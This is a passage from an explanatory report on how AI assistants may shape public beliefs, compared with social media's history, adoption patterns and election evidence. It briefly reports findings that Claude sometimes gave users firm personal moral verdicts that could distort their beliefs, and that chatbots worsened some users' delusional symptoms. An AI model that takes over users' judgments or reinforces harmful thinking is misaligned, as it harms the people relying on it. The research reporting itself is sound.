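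They distinguish offloading a belief from delegating research. Someone who asks an assistant to collect the arguments for and against a policy, and then makes up her own mind, has delegated only the research. Someone who supports the policy mainly because the assistant endorsed it has offloaded the belief. Offloading can also compound. If a person relies on an assistant to tell her which news sources are reliable, everything she later believes because of those sources depends on that first answer.

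The definition covers a lot of harmless behaviour. A patient who believes her doctor's diagnosis and takes the pills seems to meet all three conditions. Guingrich and colleagues say that AI is different because it generates and frames a claim instead of passing on a belief held elsewhere, but doctors and newspaper columnists frame claims too. Sharma and colleagues, more cautiously, argue that deference is not harmful in itself and that losing a skill need not be. For example, someone who uses GPS can forget how to navigate by the stars and still know where she is.

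Much therefore depends on how reliable the assistant is. If it is accurate enough, people can do better by deferring to it than by weighing its answer against their own impression, as with the AI labels on news stories. But people who defer to the same few assistants also make the same mistakes.

The best experiment on whether people reason less well after relying on an assistant comes from schools. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full answers, and some had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. Then all the students took an exam without AI. Compared with students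 who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower and those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same.

The school experiment found a real harm, but a change in design removed most of it, so both sides can cite the result. The experiment was also about learning to solve equations. It did not test whether people who rely on an assistant for months become worse at judging claims about immigration or vaccines when they don't have it, which is what pessimists need to show.

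Records of ordinary use add a little evidence. Some people asked Claude whether they were good people, or which of their relatives was in the wrong, and Claude sometimes gave a firm verdict. Sharma and colleagues found severe cases of this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They found no clear sign that anyone had adopted values that were not their own, but that would rarely be visible in a transcript. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude had at least moderate potential to distort their beliefs or take over their judgments.

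Optimists would add that few people reasoned independently about politics before they had assistants. Someone who replaces a favourite commentator with a chatbot was already deferring to someone else, and the chatbot may be a better source.

### Does AI share what made social media harmful?

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, a 2024 essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that AI shares five attributes of social media that had harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. They thought the harm could be avoided, and wanted governments to act early through rules on advertising, competition law and publicly owned AI.

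Virality carries over least from social media to AI assistants. They argue that a post on social media can reach millions of people within minutes, and that outrage spreads because people click on it and share it. An assistant's reply normally goes to one person, so no crowd rewards the assistant for making it more outrageous. Their examples are mostly about AI-written material on social media, such as a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. That is a real problem with feeds, but it would exist even if nobody asked an assistant a question. Grok's public replies on X are a partial exception, because other users can see and share them.

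AI assistants also lock users in, but less strongly than social media does. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and getting everyone to leave at once is very hard. A user who switches assistants may lose years of saved history and preferences, but she doesn't have to persuade anyone else to switch. She can also put the same question to two assistants. One company is therefore less likely to end up with every user. Conlon and Schwardmann note that ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, but that several competitors had hundreds of millions. A market with a few large firms is still concentrated, and each firm's choices about accuracy affect many people.

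Surveillance does carry over from social media to assistants, and may become more intimate, since people tell assistants things they would never post. Schneier and Sanders worry that this knowledge will make manipulation easier. Hackenburg and colleagues found, mildly reassuringly, that tailoring arguments to the individual added little to a model's persuasiveness. But their models had only a few facts about each person, and an assistant with a year of someone's private conversations would have far more.

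The advertising argument has held up best. Schneier and Sanders predicted that AI companies would come under pressure to put adverts in conversations, and in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test them in ChatGPT. They point out that people have learned to scroll past adverts in search results, but that a user can't easily tell whether a chatbot recommends a product because it is good or because the manufacturer paid. Biased product recommendations do little damage to public debate. The larger danger is that dependence on advertising could lead AI companies to put engagement before everything else, as Schneier and Sanders say it did at social media companies.

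## The case that AI assistants will change beliefs little

Many political scientists doubt that AI assistants will change what a lot of people believe, although optimists and pessimists both expect them to. Researchers in their field have been measuring attempts to persuade the public for decades, and most of the effects they have found are small and short-lived.

### Why persuasion is hard

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that AI makes political material easy to produce but doesn't make people read or believe it. They expect most people to go on consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve. They think AI will mostly reinforce the habits people already have.

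The argument is that an assistant's effect on average opinion is roughly the product of several small numbers: the share of people who discuss politics with it, how far each of them moves, and the fraction of the movement that lasts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Suppose a chatbot had moved all of them 4 points in the same direction on a 100-point scale, about as far as the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters. Average opinion would have moved by 0.08 × 4, or about a third of a point. If half of that faded by election day, a sixth of a point would be left.

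Even this is probably too high, because people ask chatbots for political facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for. But the 8% leaves out anyone who asked about vaccines or immigration without thinking of the election. Jonathan Nagler of New York University, whose work Bode and Groome describe, found that 5% to 18% of queries in his collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations were political. These users may not be typical, but the range suggests people talk to assistants about politics more than the Pew figure implies.

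*Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews evidence on how much political messages change individual people's views and behaviour. One team combined 40 field experiments on campaigning in American general elections and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. The team's nine new experiments also averaged zero. Another team showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, and turnout barely changed. Fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs, but they hardly affect how people feel about a candidate or how they intend to vote.

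The result on fact-checks shows a weakness in the argument. Most of this research measured votes and attitudes to candidates, which are unusually hard to change. An assistant could correct or spread many factual errors without affecting an election.

Simon and Altay also argue that people are harder to fool than many forecasters assume. A review covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries found that they were good at spotting false news, and that they doubted true news more often than they believed false news. People who consume a lot of misinformation have usually gone looking for it. If demand limits how much misinformation people consume, increasing the supply won't make much difference.

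AI has shifted opinions in experiments, but AI assistants may still change beliefs little in practice, because campaigns would have to find their own audience. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that persuasion by chatbot costs $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but that traditional methods are easier to expand.

Popular assistants don't have that problem, since hundreds of millions of people already use them every week. Simon and Altay reply by comparing assistants to spouses. People rarely change their politics much to match a partner's, and couples agree mainly because people choose partners who already share their views. They therefore doubt that a chatbot would convert someone whose spouse can't. This is a good argument about party loyalty, but it is less convincing about facts, because few people rely on their spouse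 for information about vaccines or tax law.

Nyhan and colleagues allow for two larger effects. AI may help groups with few resources to monitor people and produce material, and governments that control AI development may build their preferred narratives into it. A case from October 2026 shows how AI can make material easier to produce. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. Simon and Altay think people are fairly safe because they rely on sources they trust, but this reliance gives little protection when a trusted source publishes a fabricated story.

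### The elections of 2024

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats to the 2026 Midterms* (2026), experts called the 2024 US presidential election the "first AI election". They warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and invented evidence of fraud. Simon and Altay quote one prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cite a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information.

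Little of this happened. Simon and Altay collected counts from several countries:

| Place | What the researchers or companies counted | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Claims that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified | Under 1% |
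| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |
| EU and French elections | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 11 cases |

Politicians and their supporters mostly misled people in familiar ways, with false statements and real pictures taken out of context. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects on elections but not subtle ones.

These counts of fakes can miss AI-written text, which nobody can reliably recognise, and they don't measure what anyone believed. The warnings may also have helped to prevent what people feared. Simon and Altay accept that worry about AI may have done some good. If so, the quiet year doesn't prove that the worry was unfounded.

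The quiet in 2024 also reflects how little campaigns used AI. Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That implies a 2024 total of around $60,000. So 2024 was a fair test of the forecast that AI fakes would be everywhere, but it provides little evidence about the effects of widespread fakes.

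### The 2026 midterms

Fears about AI's effect on elections returned before the 2026 midterms. In October 2025, Schneier and Sanders warned that AI would influence the midterms more than many people had feared it would influence the 2024 election, the Berkman Klein Center reported. In a Marist survey cited by FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the vote. When researchers tested chatbots' safeguards, several chatbots produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an *Atlantic* article excerpted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).

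This time campaigns did use AI heavily. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of their AI videos carried no disclosure. Yet Kotran, who had predicted that deepfakes would cause a cascade of crises, quotes a field report by Harvard's Ash Center that found "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters" by late October.

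This is better evidence than the 2024 counts, because voters saw far more AI-made material and still no scandal followed. But the Ash Center's finding stops before election day, when a late fake would do the most damage, and it covers only deception that somebody noticed. Campaigns were also using chatbots to talk with voters. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that these chatbots can give false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. No one else sees these conversations, so a search for viral deepfakes would miss any false claims in them.

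Schneier and Sanders (2025) predicted that the most important uses of AI in 2026 might come to light only long afterwards, as happened with data in 2016. Donald Trump's campaign played down its use of data that year, and the public learned only later that it had worked with Cambridge Analytica, a firm that exploited voters' social media data. The comparison also supports the sceptics, because Simon and Altay consider the stories about Cambridge Analytica's power over voters exaggerated, and a campaign's secrecy about a method doesn't show that the method worked well.

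Neither set of findings reveals much about assistants, because researchers were looking for AI-made material that reached voters through feeds, adverts and messages. An assistant could instead influence people through thousands of ordinary answers, none of them fake. The evidence on the accuracy of those answers is fairly good. In an audit summarised by Bode and Groome, Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots gave correct answers about 92% to 95% of the time on when, where and how to vote and who was eligible, though they did worse in Spanish.

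### Why technology panics recur

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for maladjusted children, and his work helped bring in restrictive laws. Hardly anyone worries about either now. Orben (2020) argues in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that such alarms follow a four-stage cycle.

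First, people connect a new technology with a problem that already troubles them, such as teenage violence. Politicians then gain attention by sharing the concern, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from the beginning, because they have no accepted theory of how media affect people to carry over from the last technology. They ask whether the new medium harms children in general, then which children and which content, and eventually whether troubled children simply use it more. Before they finish, another technology arrives, the public loses interest in the old one, and the research starts again. Orben compares this cycle to Sisyphus's endless task of pushing a boulder uphill.

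Simon and Altay describe the alarm about AI and elections as another turn of this cycle. They try to break the cycle by applying what researchers already know about persuasion. They may carry over too much, because an advert interrupts people who want to do something else, whereas an assistant answers a question they have asked. Orben herself advises researchers to concentrate on what is unique about a technology.

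Her theory also gives less support to the small-effects view than it seems to. In her account, panics end because a new technology distracts people, and only rarely because research has shown the old one to be safe. So the fact that parents stopped worrying about television isn't evidence that it was harmless. She also draws on the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are obvious, society has adapted to it and changing it is slow and expensive. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and a colleague said in a later report in *Science* that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold companies to account. She worries both about false alarms and about real harms that go unproven.

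Orben's criticism applies to utopian forecasts as well as dystopian ones because, she notes, both often assume that a technology affects everyone in the same way. Someone who dismisses the pessimists as panicking should be equally suspicious of the claim that assistants will persuade the public to accept expert opinion.

### How small effects could still matter

A tiny average effect can decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If one Florida voter in 10,000 had switched from Bush to Al Gore, Gore would have won. But almost anything could have decided a race that close, including the ballot's design. The effect also has to favour one side, and assistants that moved both parties' voters towards the middle might leave the result unchanged. Small effects can therefore matter for who governs, but it doesn't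 follow that they matter much for how well informed people are.

The stronger reply is that small effects can accumulate. Allcott and colleagues cite growth in American affective polarization of 0.021 standard deviations a year. A simple experiment with two equal groups would need about 70,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, but over 42 years it adds up to almost 0.9 standard deviations.

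Whether an assistant's influence would build up like this depends on how quickly it fades. Suppose that each year, using an assistant shifts a belief by s standard deviations and a fraction f of the accumulated shift fades. The total then approaches s/f. If s is 0.02 and half the shift fades each year, the total never exceeds 0.04. If only 5% fades, the total approaches 0.4, four times the effect that leaving Facebook had on people's knowledge of the news. The eight-month advertising experiment suggests that repetition adds little, though it tested adverts and measured turnout. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs after a conversation with AI lasted at least two months. Neither study tested several years of daily use.

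Slow change would also be hard to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mass deception by deepfakes would cause a visible scandal 90% of the time, and a gradual drift in beliefs would cause one 5% of the time. An election without a scandal then lowers the odds of mass deception by about 90%, but the odds of gradual drift by only 5%. The midterms should therefore make people much less worried about mass deception and leave their view of gradual drift almost unchanged.

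### What would refute the small-effects view

"Little" could describe almost any result, so a fair test needs a threshold set in advance. Researchers could recruit people who don't use an assistant, give a random half of them an ordinary one for a year, and measure everyone's factual beliefs and political attitudes when the year ends and again six months after access stops. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the groups, still present at the second measurement, would be strong evidence against the view that assistants change beliefs little. With about 3,100 people, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The researchers would have to avoid instructing the assistant to persuade or debunk, because sceptics already accept that a conversation designed to change minds can do so.

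To measure effects on non-users as well, researchers would need a natural experiment that compares places where assistants spread early with places where they spread late. If beliefs changed much more in the early places, the view that assistants change beliefs little would be wrong, even if each user seemed to change very little. Large effects from assistants under authoritarian governments would not contradict Nyhan and colleagues, who expect state control to be one of the exceptions.

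## Do the first users tell us about later users?

The forecasts of improvement, harm and little change are all based on people who already use assistants or who agreed to use one for a study. How much we can learn from their experience about everyone else depends on how much the two groups differ and how many people have yet to start using assistants.

### Who joined social media, and when

Pew Research Center's *Social Media Usage* combines 27 surveys of American adults. Only 7% of adults used a social networking site in 2005, rising to 50% in 2011 and 65% in 2015. In 2005, 12% of college graduates were users, compared with 4% of people with no college education. Ten years later the figures were 76% and 54%. The experts of 2004, some of whom generalised from their own lives online, were even less like the people who joined later than these early users were.

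The 2005 figures are rough because Pew changed its question as sites gained and lost popularity. Perrin (2015) compiled the series and lists the wordings. The 2005 question mentioned Friendster and LinkedIn but not Facebook, so some students on Facebook may have answered no.

At first, only students could join Facebook. In May 2006, Facebook (2006) announced that it also supported more than 1,000 workplaces, and on 26 September it opened the site to anyone with a valid email address. The number of visitors then doubled. Over a year, visitors aged 18 to 24 increased by 38% and those aged 12 to 17 by 149%, according to comScore figures reported by Digital Trends. The Pew Internet & American Life Project's *Twitter and Status Updating, Fall 2009* (2009) gives the median user's age as 26 in May 2008 and 33 by the autumn of 2009. Judgments of Facebook made before mid-2006 were therefore based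 on how students behaved on it.

Twitter's first users were young too, but they weren't especially well off. Benton's *Twitter and status updating* reports that about a fifth of online adults under 35 had used Twitter or a similar service, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center (2009) found that 17% of internet users in households earning under $30,000 used these services, against 10% in households earning more than $75,000. Pew attributes this to young people earning less. Social networking sites showed the opposite income pattern.

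The sociologist Eszter Hargittai warned in 2004 that average users know less than academics tend to assume. To study who took up Twitter, she and a colleague later surveyed 505 young American adults in 2009 and again in 2010. Those with better internet skills were more likely to join, as were those interested in celebrity and entertainment news, but interest in politics made no difference. Anyone who studied Twitter's effect on political debate in 2009 was probably observing a minority of its users.

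Nobody can say how much of the optimists' error came from changes in who used social media, because the deactivation experiments began more than a decade after 2005. Those changes are unlikely to explain all of the error. Half of American adults already used these sites by 2011, when Facebook's role in Egypt persuaded many people that the optimists had been right. Forecasters can therefore be wrong even when they observe a large and fairly ordinary group of users.

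### Who uses AI assistants now

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots and about a quarter used them every day. Social networking sites had almost the same share of adults in 2011, which allows a direct comparison:

| Share who are users | Social networking, 2005 | Social networking, 2011 | Social networking, 2015 | Chatbots, 2026 |
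|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 7% | 50% | 65% | 49% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 12% | 80% | 90% | 66% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 8% | 60% | 77% | 61% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 5% | 37% | 51% | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 2% | 13% | 35% | 23% |
| Women | 6% | 52% | 68% | 47% |
| Men | 8% | 48% | 62% | 50% |
| Lowest income group | 4% | 42% | 56% | 41% |
| Highest income group | 12% | 65% | 78% | 66% |

Chatbot users are spread more evenly across age groups than social networkers were in 2011. The gap in use between rich and poor is about the same, although Pew drew its income brackets differently in the two series. On education, Digital Applied (2026), a marketing company, cites a 2025 Brookings analysis in which 67% of graduates had used generative AI for personal purposes, compared with 57% overall. Graduates were therefore about 1.2 times as likely as the average adult to have used it. The ratio for social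 networking was the same in 2011, down from 1.7 in 2005.

Some of these differences have shrunk quickly. In 2023 adults under 30 were eight times as likely as those over 65 to have used ChatGPT, and by 2026 they were three times as likely, according to Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*. Men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots in 2024, and that gap has closed, though 27% of men use them daily compared with 20% of women.

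Of the half of adults who don't use chatbots, about 70% told Pew that they were unlikely to start within a year, and only 5% thought it highly likely. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, more than cited privacy or accuracy, and fewer than a third cited not knowing how. Those who do start may trust assistants less than current users do. In the conspiracy trials, AI changed the beliefs of distrustful people somewhat less, so late joiners might benefit less from an accurate assistant and be harmed less by a misleading one.

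When companies can put AI into products people already use, people's plans are a poor guide to whether they will use it. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read these summaries without using a chatbot.

### Early for some purposes

By February 2026, American chatbot users were no longer early adopters, or soon wouldn't be. The survey's margin of error was 1.6 percentage points, so it can't show whether they were still a minority.

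Worldwide, users are still early adopters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users at more than a billion, or roughly one adult in six. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that relative growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia, and that more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English.

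Later users will differ from the first Americans to sign up in more than caution and education. Many will live in countries with a weak or controlled press, where an assistant could replace a much worse source of information. The most favourable findings on digital media came from emerging democracies, and the same could be true of assistants. But models answer more favourably about China's government when asked in Chinese, so some later users may get worse answers than the first ones did.

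Whether today's users count as early depends as much on what they use assistants for as on where they live. About four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, and 38% of workers use them for tasks at work. Only 13% of adults use them to get news, and 10% for emotional support. The share of American adults using social networking sites passed 13% some time between 2006 and 2008, soon after Facebook opened to the public. A forecast of how assistants will affect people's knowledge of the news is therefore based on about as small a share of adults as a forecast about social media was then. But 13% understates how many people could form political beliefs with an assistant's help, since someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe may not think of the answer as news.

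Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's first users were disproportionately male. About 80% had typically masculine names when it was released, as Quartz reports. In October 2026 OpenAI published an update that covers a million messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files:

| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
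|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that people now use about one message in five to look things up, and roughly as many for writing. Someone who studied ChatGPT in early 2024 would have found that people used it largely for work. By late 2026 they used it more often for advice and information outside work, which probably gives it more chances to affect what they believe about the world.

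OpenAI used a language model to classify the messages behind these figures, and left out business accounts, its coding agent and users who don't let the company train on their data, who may be unusually cautious. Some of the fall in programming is probably due to people moving to coding agents, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests. The update also doesn't quite match the original study, which put non-work messages above 70% by mid-2025. More than a year later, the share in the newer files is 68%.

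The figures also count messages rather than people, so someone who sends fifty a day counts fifty times as much as someone who sends one. They can't show whether use changed because new people joined or because existing users changed their habits, though both probably happened. OpenAI's June analysis found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than they had at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. People who join late also start as beginners, so how they use an assistant in their first weeks may be a poor guide to how they use it in their second year.

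### How selection distorts a forecast

Selection bias arises when the people or places in a study differ from the rest in ways connected with the size of the effect. The Opower trials, in which the first sites saved more electricity than the later ones, are a clear example, and Allcott sets out the condition they failed to meet. Let τ be the effect on a person, D show whether that person belongs to the group under study, and X stand for known characteristics such as age and income. The early results are a safe guide if D is independent of τ once we take X into account. In other words, people of the same age and income should respond equally on average whether or not they were in the study. The forecast is then

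E[τ | later users] = Σₓ E[τ | early users, X = x] × P(X = x | later users).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that early users under 50 gain 5 points on a test of factual knowledge and older ones gain 1. If 80% of early users are under 50, their average gain is 4.2 points. If only 40% of later users are under 50, adjusting for age gives a predicted gain of 2.6. But suppose the older early users were mostly retired engineers, and the older people who join later lose 2 points. The true average for later users is then a gain of 0.8. Adjusting for age removed less than half of the error because the older early users differed from the older later users in ways other than age.

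The bias in the Opower trials is more worrying because the trials didn't rely on volunteers, who are the usual source of bias. The company posted its letters to every household in the treatment group, and only about 0.6% opted out in the first year. Most people didn't know they were in an experiment. Part of the bias came from profit-making electricity companies. Many of them waited until others had shown that the letters worked, and their customers responded less, perhaps because they trusted their supplier less.

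Allcott also describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. The trials accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation did well and its use nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. For some patients there, drugs might have been the better choice. The debunking trials resemble this case because researchers gave the assistant instructions that it doesn't have when ordinary users talk to it.

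Differences between current and later users can mislead a forecaster more when more people have yet to join. Suppose that assistants raise current users' scores by 3 points on average. With 49% of Americans already using them, the other 51% would have to lose an average of 2.9 points for the gain to disappear once everyone had joined. In 2005, when 7% of adults used social networking sites, an average loss of 0.2 points among the rest would have cancelled the same gain. For news, which 13% use assistants to get, the loss would have to be 0.4 points. American forecasts about general use are therefore much safer from this error than early forecasts about social media were, but forecasts about news are only slightly safer.

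The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the average effect on current users. The trials have measured something else.

### Volunteers, commentators and reported harms

The paid volunteers in the trials on conspiracy beliefs had to hold whatever conversation the researchers assigned, so the trials can't show which believers would choose to discuss their theory with an assistant at home, or why. They might be the ones who already have doubts, in which case the trials understate how far an accurate assistant would move them. Or they might be looking for support, and end the conversation when they don't get it.

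Researchers recruited participants for the debunking studies in much the same way as for the experiments on flattery and political persuasion, so anyone who dismisses the debunking results because the participants were unusual should be just as wary of the others. The direction of the bias isn't obvious in either case. Paid participants may care less about the answer than people who ask because they want to know, which would make the measured effects too small.

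Commentators are a different kind of unusual user. Hanania's argument that trust in assistants carries over from car repairs to politics began with his own use of ChatGPT. About one in five American adults feels very or extremely confident using a chatbot, compared with 6% of those over 65. People who write about assistants for a living are probably in the confident group, and may know when to rephrase a question or check a source. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what most people get from an assistant, though a reasonable one to what a skilled user can get.

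Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and the most pessimistic about AI, so we shouldn't picture typical users as enthusiasts. In Pew's survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 14% expected a positive one. These answers concern AI in general rather than its effect on beliefs, but they suggest that using an assistant a lot doesn't by itself make people optimistic.

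Reports of harm come from unusual users. The logs of delusional conversations came from people who had been hurt, and The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched* describes concern about people who developed harmful thoughts after long hours with chatbots. Only 4% of American adults say they use chatbots almost constantly. What these cases imply for later users depends on whether these people were unusual because they used chatbots so much or because they were already vulnerable.

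If long use causes the harm, harm should become more common as people use assistants more, and OpenAI's figures suggest that people do use them more. One in five adults under 30 already uses chatbots for emotional support or advice. If prior vulnerability matters most, the rate of harm among later users could stay the same, or fall if vulnerable people were among the first to join. Some evidence supports each explanation. Models handled self-harm worse in long conversations, but the chatbots in the hospital records had mostly worsened existing symptoms. Both explanations could be true if long conversations are dangerous mainly for vulnerable people.

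### Data that would show a difference

The easiest step would be for researchers to ask the people in their trials when they first used an assistant and how often they use one now, and to recruit many people who have never used one. They could then report the effect separately for each group, though this requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the effects on two equal groups, a study needs about 12,500 people, four times as many as it would need to detect an average effect of that size. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited far more than that for their study of persuasion.

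Researchers could also vary the payment, offering random groups of non-users $10, $50 or $200 to use an assistant for six months. Few uninterested people will accept $10, but many might accept $200. If the benefit shrinks as the payment rises, reluctant users gain less, and forecasts based on today's users are probably too optimistic. If it grows, the forecasts are too pessimistic. A large payment might itself change how participants behave, so the researchers should also pay $200 to some people who would have accepted $10.

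To deal with compulsory conversations, researchers could also ask all participants beforehand whether they would prefer to discuss their belief with an AI or do something else. They could then let a random half choose and randomly assign the other half to one or the other. This would allow them to compare the effect on people who want the conversation with the effect on those who would avoid it.

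To separate changes in users from changes in the product, a team could repeat one trial every year with new users and the same stored version of a model. Any trend in the results would then be due to the people or the world around them. Companies could also publish what people ask about, grouped by when they signed up. OpenAI already divides its messages by country, age, plan and purpose. If it compared people who joined in 2023 with people who joined in 2026, each in their sixth month, length of use wouldn't explain the difference. The comparison still wouldn't show whether anyone's beliefs had become more accurate, so the company or outside researchers would have to survey the same people.

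AI search summaries are the closest equivalent to Opower's letters, because people see them without asking. A search company could withhold the summaries from a random share of its users for a year and test what both groups know. The results would cover many people who say they will never use a chatbot.

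## How ranking for engagement changed social media

Later users of social media may have responded differently from the first ones, but they were also using a different product. In 2005, a Facebook user had to visit her friends' profiles to find out what they had posted. By 2018, she saw a list of posts that software had sorted largely by how likely she was to react to them.

### From profile pages to ranked feeds

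Facebook launched its News Feed late on 5 September 2006, according to Fortune (2016). The site then had about 10 million active users. ETCentric's *Facebook* quotes the announcement, which promised "a personalized list of news stories" about friends, including when "your crush is single again". Many users hated it. Three days later Facebook (2006) gave them more control over what the feed revealed and to whom. The dispute was about privacy and hardly touched on the order of the stories.

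Facebook added the Like button in February 2009, and Twitter began adding a Retweet button that November. The buttons gave the companies a simple record of what people reacted to. In October 2009 Facebook offered two versions of its home page, a "Live Feed" of everything as it happened and a News Feed of selected stories. eWeek's *Facebook Offers Real-Time, Highlight Reel News Feed for the Homepage* quotes Facebook as saying it selected stories partly by "how likely you are to interact with that story". This was already engagement-based ranking, though much cruder than what came later.

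| Date | Change in the product | Where the early forecasts stood |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Facebook launches News Feed | Two years after the first expert survey, and the year of Benkler's book |
| February 2009 | Facebook adds the Like button | About a year after the survey on tolerance |
| October–November 2009 | Facebook selects stories by likely interaction; Twitter adds the Retweet button | Just before the survey on intelligence |
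| 2012 | YouTube starts to favour videos that people watch for longer over those they merely click on | A year after the revolutions in Tunisia and Egypt |
| 2016 | Twitter starts ranking its timeline | Ten years after Benkler's book |
| January 2018 | Facebook starts to favour "meaningful social interactions" | Eight years after the survey on intelligence |

The experts who answered in 2004 were therefore judging an internet with none of these features. Those who answered in the winter of 2009–10 could already see a ranked feed if they used Facebook.

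### How the software orders posts

In an engineering post, Facebook (2021) explained how its feed worked. When a user opens the app, software gathers the posts she could see, on average more than 1,000 a day, and a quick model cuts them to about 500. Larger models then estimate how likely she is to like each post, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. A final step varies the mix, so that she doesn't get five videos in a row. If p₁ is the probability of a like, p₂ the probability of a comment, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights, the score is

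V = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ.

The probabilities come from records of what people did before, but companies choose the weights and change them often. In the list that Twitter published in spring 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75, according to a reading quoted by NYU CSMaP. In a later list reported by Social Media Today, a reply gets only 13.5 points, while an answered reply still gets 75. According to an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Twitter stored the weights separately from its main code because it adjusted them so frequently.

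X still uses the same basic method. PPC Land reports that X published new ranking code on 20 January 2026, in which a model adapted from Grok makes the predictions. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the final score is a weighted combination of probabilities.

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports the points that Facebook adopted for 2018, taken from documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a comment of more than a few words 30. To see how much the ranking depends on these weights, suppose a user could see either a friend's holiday photo or an insulting political post. The probabilities below are invented.

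| | Holiday photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of an "angry" reaction | 0% | 4% |
| Chance of a longer comment | 1% | 4% |
| Score if every action is worth 1 point | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Score with the 2018 points | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| Score with the 2018 points, but "angry" worth 0 | 0.60 | 1.26 |

The photo comes first by a wide margin with equal weights, but the 2018 points put the insult first, even though the user is as likely to react to each post as before. Giving no points for anger, as Facebook later did, doesn't restore the original order, because 1.20 of the insult's 1.46 points come from comments.

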